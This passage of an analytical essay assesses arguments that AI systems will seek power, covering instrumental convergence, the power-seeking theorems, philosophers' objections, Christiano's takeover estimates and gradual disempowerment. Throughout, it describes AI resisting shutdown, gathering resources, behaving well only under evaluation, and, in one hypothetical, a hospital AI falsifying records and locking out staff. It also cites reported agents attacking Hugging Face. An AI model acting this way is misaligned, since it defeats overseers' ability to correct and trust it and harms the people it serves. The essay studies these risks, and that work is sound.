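Omohundro gave an early version of the classic argument in his 2008 paper *The Basic AI Drives*. He wrote that unless its designers took special precautions, a chess-playing robot would resist shutdown, break into other computers to copy itself, and gather resources. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom stated the general thesis of instrumental convergence, which is that many intelligent agents will probably pursue certain subgoals because these make success more likely across a wide range of final goals and situations. His candidates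 included survival, keeping one's goals unchanged, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky built a route to catastrophe on this idea:

1. Someone builds an AI that is far more capable than people.
2. It has a final goal that doesn't require people to survive or stay in charge.
3. More resources and more security would always help it achieve that goal.
4. It takes whatever action serves the goal best, so it takes control from people, who might otherwise switch it off or compete with it.

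The last two steps assume a global maximizer. AlphaZero plays chess far better than any human but shows none of the drives on Omohundro's list, because its objective covers only the current game and its only actions are moves on the board.

A modest target doesn't make a maximizer safe. Bostrom discusses an AI whose goal is to make a million paperclips. Suppose it has made them and is 99.9999% sure of its count, and turning a city into counting equipment would raise that to 99.99999%. A maximizer that cares about nothing else would convert the city, because a tiny gain is better than none. An agent that ignores gains below some margin, like the bounded version of the delivery robot, would stop. Without global maximization, the classic argument gives reason to expect an agent to gather resources and resist shutdown only where doing so makes a large difference to its goal.

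Yudkowsky and Nate Soares rely less on the axioms in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that companies grow modern AI instead of designing it, and that training a machine on hard problems strengthens its tendency to pursue an outcome despite every obstacle. What the machine pursues may have little to do with what its developers wanted. For example, evolution favored humans who liked energy-rich food, but humans went on to invent sweeteners with almost no energy. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI to have a messy set of strange preferences rather than one neat utility function. But they think that if more resources could always further satisfy even one of those preferences, people would die because the AI would use their land and energy for something else.

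This version drops the single objective but keeps most other features of a global maximizer. Suppose an AI has ten preferences, and a few computers would satisfy nine of them. The tenth then determines what it does with every spare resource, unless one of the other nine is a strong enough concern for people to restrain it. This threat model also requires the AI to look for spare resources, whereas today's agents generally stop when a task ends. The agents that attacked Hugging Face support the claim about persistence, since they kept working on tasks they couldn't solve, but their goal was a test score, which has a maximum.

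### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Several researchers have tried to prove instrumental convergence instead of arguing from examples. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, studied an agent that moves among a finite number of states, receives a reward in each, and always follows the best possible policy. They defined the power of a state s as

power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[ V(s) − R(s) ]

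where V(s) is the highest discounted total reward the agent can get starting from s, and R(s) is the reward for s itself, which it can no longer influence. E averages over possible reward functions, and the factor in front puts the result on the scale of a single reward.

Suppose the reward for each state is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has been switched off stays in one state forever, so its power is 1/2. If it can choose between two states and stay in the better one, its power is 2/3, the average of the higher of two random numbers. With ten states to choose from, its power is 10/11.

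The main result comes from counting how many ways of assigning utilities favor survival. Suppose Pac-Man can either die by walking into a ghost or survive and reach a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes. Death is the best outcome in two of them, and a fruit is best in the other four. With 99 ways to survive instead of two, death would be best in only 1% of cases. Turner and colleagues proved a general version for agents that maximize their average reward over an unlimited future. If such an agent can never leave the shutdown state but could instead settle in several other states, avoiding shutdown is optimal for most reward functions.

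"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" conjectures, but does not prove, that optimal agents would gather resources at other agents' expense. Its theorems also cover only optimal policies in environments with finitely many states, all of which the agent can observe. Turner's later point that a trained policy need not pursue the reward function at all applies here too.

### Extending the theorems beyond maximizers

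*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption of optimality. Its theorem requires only that a decision procedure be retargetable, meaning that changing its settings can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. For example, a procedure might read a number from 1 to 6 and let Pac-Man die only if the number is 1. This procedure doesn't maximize anything, but Pac-Man survives under five of the six settings. The theorem doesn't apply to a procedure that walks Pac-Man into a ghost whatever its settings.

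The agent still has to be competent. Someone who turns a steering wheel at random won't get far, but someone who picks a destination at random and drives there will need fuel and a working car. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player collects treasure in a temple. An early learning algorithm called DQN never learned to leave the first room, so changing the rewards could not redirect it to another room. A better algorithm might be able to explore three more rooms. The agent may then stay in the first room if a key there is worth more than a sword further on, but swapping the two rewards would send it out to get the sword.

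"Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power" infers that better training methods will be more retargetable, and that sufficiently advanced ones will tend to produce agents that seek power in the real world. The paper acknowledges that this inference goes beyond its mathematics. Its result does show, however, that the counting argument depends on an agent that selects outcomes and can reach many of them, not on maximization. The worrying version of the result doesn't apply to an agent that selects actions for their own sake, for example because it has learned never to interfere with a technician.

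Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* assumes expected utility maximizers and examines what we can predict about their behavior if we know nothing about their goals. In the paper's simplest definition of power, one position is more powerful than another if it offers all the same possibilities and some extra ones. An agent with randomly generated goals is more likely to choose the more powerful position. Survival usually gives an agent more power in this sense, because a surviving agent could always do nothing. So does free information, because an agent can ignore it.

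Most real choices exchange one kind of power for another. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One position lets an agent rule out any outcome it likes, leaving the other nine equally likely. The other position lets it choose an outcome to have a chance of 3/12, while the rest have 1/12 each. The expected utilities depend on what the agent wants:

| Agent's utilities | Rule out one outcome | Favor one outcome |
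|---|---|---|
| Nine outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| One outcome worth 1, nine worth 0 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

An agent that is easy to please chooses the first position, and one that is hard to please chooses the second. We can't use any measure of power to predict which position an agent will prefer unless we know something about its goals. This problem doesn't arise with near-absolute power, because it makes almost every outcome available.

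One agent can also have power without reducing another's. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who would each accept anybody's suggestion, so each has complete power over the toppings. Conflict arises when agents want different things and won't give way.

### Philosophers' objections

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that Bostrom's thesis combines claims of very different strength. The claim that power would help an agent achieve its goals is weaker than the claim that the agent will pursue it. The argument for catastrophe needs a still stronger claim, that many agents will pursue enough power to disempower humanity permanently. He says money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

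A global maximizer with a single goal has no competing concerns, so the classic argument can go quickly from the weakest claim to the strongest. To make the same argument about any other agent, someone has to show that its competing concerns are too weak to invalidate that step.

Thorstad doesn't think the theorems show this. They rely on counting states, and he uses a thought experiment to show how that can mislead. He replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that an agent can enter but never leave, where it can only do harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favor entering it, so designers could make agents safe by telling them about it. Alternatively, a sophisticated agent might regard all of Dreamland as little different from being off. In that case, the number of states is little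 guide to whether the agent would avoid shutdown.

This is a good reason not to treat a count of states as a probability, but it doesn't undermine the delivery robot example. The robot resisted shutdown because it had a parcel to deliver, not because there were more ways to stay on.

Thorstad also questions the relevance of "most reward functions" to any particular agent. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers produces a utility function that favors robbery, but he was never likely to have it. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of options creates many more bad utility functions without making him any more dangerous. Similarly, developers don't pick an AI's goals at random.

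Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, partly answer this by counting only goals that are consistent with an agent's training rewards. Assuming that the agent learns one of these goals, and with some other simplifications, they prove that it is likely to avoid shutdown when it faces the choice in a new situation. Experiments are needed to find out how often real training produces such a goal.

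Thorstad is less convincing on what language models would do. Stuart Russell imagined an AI that was told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gave everyone tumors so that it could run more trials. Thorstad put the idea to GPT-4o, which refused and gave sensible moral reasons. But an agent can understand a moral objection and still act against it, as many of OpenAI's agents did in the attack on Hugging Face. Thorstad is more convincing when he says that no known case of an agent learning the wrong goal comes close to what the argument for catastrophe requires. The 2026 incidents were far more serious than the examples he discusses, but the published evidence doesn't show an attempt to gain lasting control over people.

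### Agents that pursue goals without maximizing

In AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI risk case*, Grace lists more than a dozen gaps in the classic argument. One is that a machine can tend to bring about an outcome without taking every opportunity to do so. She calls such machines pseudo-agents and places them roughly on a spectrum. It runs from a thermostat, through a better one that might also control the windows, to a machine that keeps a room at 68 degrees by any means, including buying research and building a mining empire. A household robot could run on a huge number of rules, such as "if you are in the hallway, move north", and might tidy a house reliably without containing anything that would push it toward the far end.

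Buyers may not want global maximizers. Employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways. If maximizers do terrible things when their goals are slightly wrong, they will also cause their owners many smaller problems, and less extreme machines will sell better.

Grace also doubts that most goals make world domination worthwhile. She wants romance in her life, and ruling the universe might help with that, but it is so difficult and would take so many resources that it is never a sensible next step. It might be easier for an AI, but the argument needs an estimate of how much easier. World domination is even less attractive to an agent with a short-term goal. For example, someone who mainly wants to win their current timed chess game shouldn't spend the time raising money to invest in better chess.

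Intelligence alone may not bring much power either. A Stone Age genius might have struggled all day to fetch water, while an average person today can order drinks from across the ocean because people share knowledge and cooperate. AI Impacts concedes that AI systems will probably be better than people at both. The 1,200 agents on OpenAI's message board are some evidence that AI systems can organize themselves without being asked. But people can still decide whether to give them money, legal rights and access.

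Grace herself gives the strongest reply to the point about pseudo-agents. Humans are pseudo-agents too, and they are already enough like maximizers to be alarming. People who seize power in a coup may have inconsistent preferences and change their minds about what they want the power for. They only need to want it strongly enough, for long enough, and have the means to take it.

Joe Carlsmith's version of the power-seeking argument, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), is about systems that plan, understand how power works and have objectives that conflict with ours. It doesn't require them to maximize anything perfectly. Some people object that humans seek power because evolution selected for it, and that AI will have a different history. Carlsmith replies that the argument doesn't rely on human nature, because power is useful for pursuing objectives whatever the agent's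 history. He takes more seriously the possibility that developers could train AI not to seek power, since such training has no counterpart in human evolution.

Inconsistency affects which plans are likely to succeed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent takes a harmful shortcut to power on only 1% of the occasions when it could. Over 100 independent occasions, it has a 63% chance of doing so at least once (1 − 0.99^100). But if a takeover needs 50 steps in a row and the agent stays on course with probability 0.9 at each, the agent completes the takeover only 0.5% of the time (0.9^50). Inconsistency therefore protects well against long secret plans, at least while nothing corrects the agent's lapses, but poorly against harm that takes one quick, irreversible action.

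### Christiano's warning

The best-known recent warning comes from Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback who recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. In lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that he put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. He uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing goals would control what happens on Earth and nobody could stop them.

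He puts the risk at about 10% for the next year alone (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He also told an interviewer that, without a slowdown, there was a one-in-three chance of superintelligence capable of overthrowing the government within a year (Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*). This higher figure is the chance that AI will have that ability, which it might not use. All these numbers are one expert's judgment and don't come from a statistical model.

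He worries about training, because developers reward models for high scores rather than for actually helping people, and models are learning to game the grading (Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*). Christiano's 2019 essay *What failure looks like* described a similar danger, in which AI keeps getting better at whatever people can measure, the measures stop tracking what people care about, and society gradually loses the ability to correct course.

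Reward-seeking can lead to conflict with people even if the objective is narrow and resets often. Suppose an AI manages a hospital and receives a monthly score based on the hospital's records. Honest work would earn it 80 points, and falsifying the records would earn it 99. If it falsifies them and the staff start to restore the true records, its score will fall back to 80, so it has a reason to lock them out until the end of the month, even if it plans no further ahead. If thousands of hospitals use copies of the same model, they could all fail in the same way at once.

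However, an AI that cares only about this month's score has no use for control next year. People could also satisfy it easily by giving it full marks, which wouldn't work with a global maximizer. Lasting control becomes attractive only if the AI's motive extends beyond the current score. Christiano's warning about takeover therefore depends on more than today's reward-seeking, but it doesn't require anything close to a single objective for the whole world.

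Testing might not detect the change early enough. Ngo and colleagues predict that policies with broad, misaligned goals will behave well only while they expect to be corrected, as in deceptive alignment. Christiano said in a lecture that systems already adjust their behavior to what they think an evaluator is looking for (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). He also described how an AI could resist a government by recruiting human allies and obscuring who was responsible for what. These tactics require planning and social skill, but not perfectly consistent preferences.

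According to Patel, Christiano expects better graders to reduce the danger for the next few generations of models, but thinks no single current approach has a better than even chance of keeping superintelligence under control.

### Threats that need no unified agent

A machine can cause an accident without having harmful goals, or any goals. Better maximization would probably have made the Uber and Cruise crashes less serious.

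Misuse does not require an AI system to have a long-term objective, because a person supplies the goal. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude models to attack about thirty organizations. The attackers divided the work into small technical tasks that looked innocent on their own, and told Claude that it was working for a security company. Claude did 80 to 90% of the work.

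Harm can also come from several systems that each follow a simple rule. In 2011, two booksellers on Amazon used formulas to price the same book about flies. One set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, and the other set its price at about 1.2706 times the first's. Each round of updates raised both prices by about 27%, and one eventually passed $23 million.

On May 6, 2010, a program sold a large number of stock-index futures at a rate tied to recent trading volume, regardless of price. US regulators found that other programs were rapidly trading the contracts back and forth, which raised the volume and made the first program sell faster. The Dow Jones index was briefly down about 9% on the day, although none of these programs was designed to crash the market.

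Gradual disempowerment, described by Jan Kulveit and colleagues in a 2025 paper of that name, is a slower process of this kind. Economies and governments serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI fills those roles, companies and states will have less reason to respond to what people want, even if every AI does exactly what its operator asks. For example, a government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies may pay less attention to voters, as some governments that depend on oil revenue do now.

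Competition could keep this going even if nobody wants it to. Suppose a company keeps people in charge of its important decisions and so shrinks 3% a year relative to a rival of the same size that doesn't. After 23 years, it will be about half the rival's size. A market like this selects for companies that hand more decisions to autonomous systems, even though the market has no objective.

AI Impacts compares AI systems with corporations, which pursue goals, seek power and don't share all of humanity's values. Much of the classic argument therefore applies to corporations too, yet few people expect them to end civilization. One possible explanation is that the people who make up a corporation can restrain it from inside. Gradual disempowerment would remove that restraint. But Grace points out that the income from AI's work will probably go to its human owners. Those owners would keep some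 influence, though other people might not.

The table shows what each threat model requires, and how much of it survives if no AI is a global maximizer:

| Threat model | Required assumption | What survives without global maximization |
|---|---|---|
| Classic takeover argument | One lasting, open-ended objective, pursued by any means | Power-seeking where it makes a large difference to the agent's goal |
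| Yudkowsky and Soares | At least one preference without limit, great ability and too little concern for people | The danger of strange goals and persistence, but not the expectation that AI will use every available resource |
| Power-seeking theorems | Optimal policies in the original; retargetable choice among outcomes in the extension | The counting argument, but not a probability for any real agent |
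| Goal-directed agents that don't maximize | Strong goals, planning ability and an opportunity | All of it, though inconsistency makes long plans less reliable |
| Christiano's warning | Highly capable systems that pursue scores or other goals people didn't intend | Most of it, but lasting takeover needs a motive that extends beyond one task |
| Accidents | A system with enough physical or digital control to do damage | All of it |
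| Misuse | A capable system and a person with a harmful goal | All of it |
| Interacting systems | Rules that amplify one another | All of it |
| Gradual disempowerment | AI that replaces people, and competition that rewards using it | All of it |

### Bounded services or broad agents

Developers may be able to avoid building anything like a global maximizer. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler argued that advanced AI could remain a collection of services, each of which does a bounded task with limited time and resources. Together the services could do anything people want done, including developing better AI, without any single service having a long-term goal for the world.

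To plan a railway, for example, one service could propose routes, another could estimate their costs and a third could look for mistakes. Elected officials would then choose a route. Drexler accepts that some services will be agents, but claims that superhuman ability doesn't require putting everything into one agent with a single lasting objective.

In the 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern Branwen had already argued against systems that only give advice. Agents can act without waiting for a person to approve each step, so their owners will tend to beat competitors whose systems wait. Agents may also learn better, because they can choose which data to collect and which calculations to run.

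The size of this advantage depends on where people intervene. Suppose a job has 100 steps that take an AI one minute each, and each human check takes five minutes. The job takes 100 minutes with no checks, 600 if a person checks every step, and 110 if they check only the plan and the result. Competition would quickly eliminate checking every step, but checking only the plan and the result adds only 10% to the time.

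AI Impacts compares agents with people who use equally advanced tools. An agent can keep the final goal in mind throughout a job and use its abilities more smoothly than a person can use a separate tool. Similarly, someone good at mental arithmetic has an advantage over someone with a calculator when shopping for groceries, but this matters less for a large investment, where getting out the calculator takes very little of the total time. Employers also can't be sure what an agent wants, which is less of a problem with tools.

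Physical machines mostly fit Drexler's picture. The soldering cell, Waymo's cars and AlphaZero all work within narrow limits, and AlphaZero is superhuman within them. One of his more ambitious ideas, services that create other services, exists on a small scale, as in MicroFactory's use of language models to design a robot's control scheme.

Software is becoming more autonomous, as Branwen expected. Language-model agents now complete tasks that would take a skilled person many hours, and customers pay for them because the agents don't need supervision at each step. Drexler expected wide-ranging ability to come from many specialized systems, but much of it now comes from a few broadly trained models. A particular service is therefore often limited by its instructions, tools and permissions rather than by what the model can do.

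Those limits are easier to remove by accident. As specified, each agent in OpenAI's test was close to one of Drexler's services, with one task, a fixed budget and no permission to communicate. But a shared internal service was enough for hundreds of them to form a group. Drexler also hoped that people could use some AI systems to check others, which works best if the systems differ enough not to collude. Many of OpenAI's agents had the same training and motive, and they cooperated readily.

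But the economic argument is stronger for some features of a global maximizer than for others. Customers will pay for agents that can use more tools and work for longer without help. They have much less reason to pay for an agent that still has its own goal after the job is finished.
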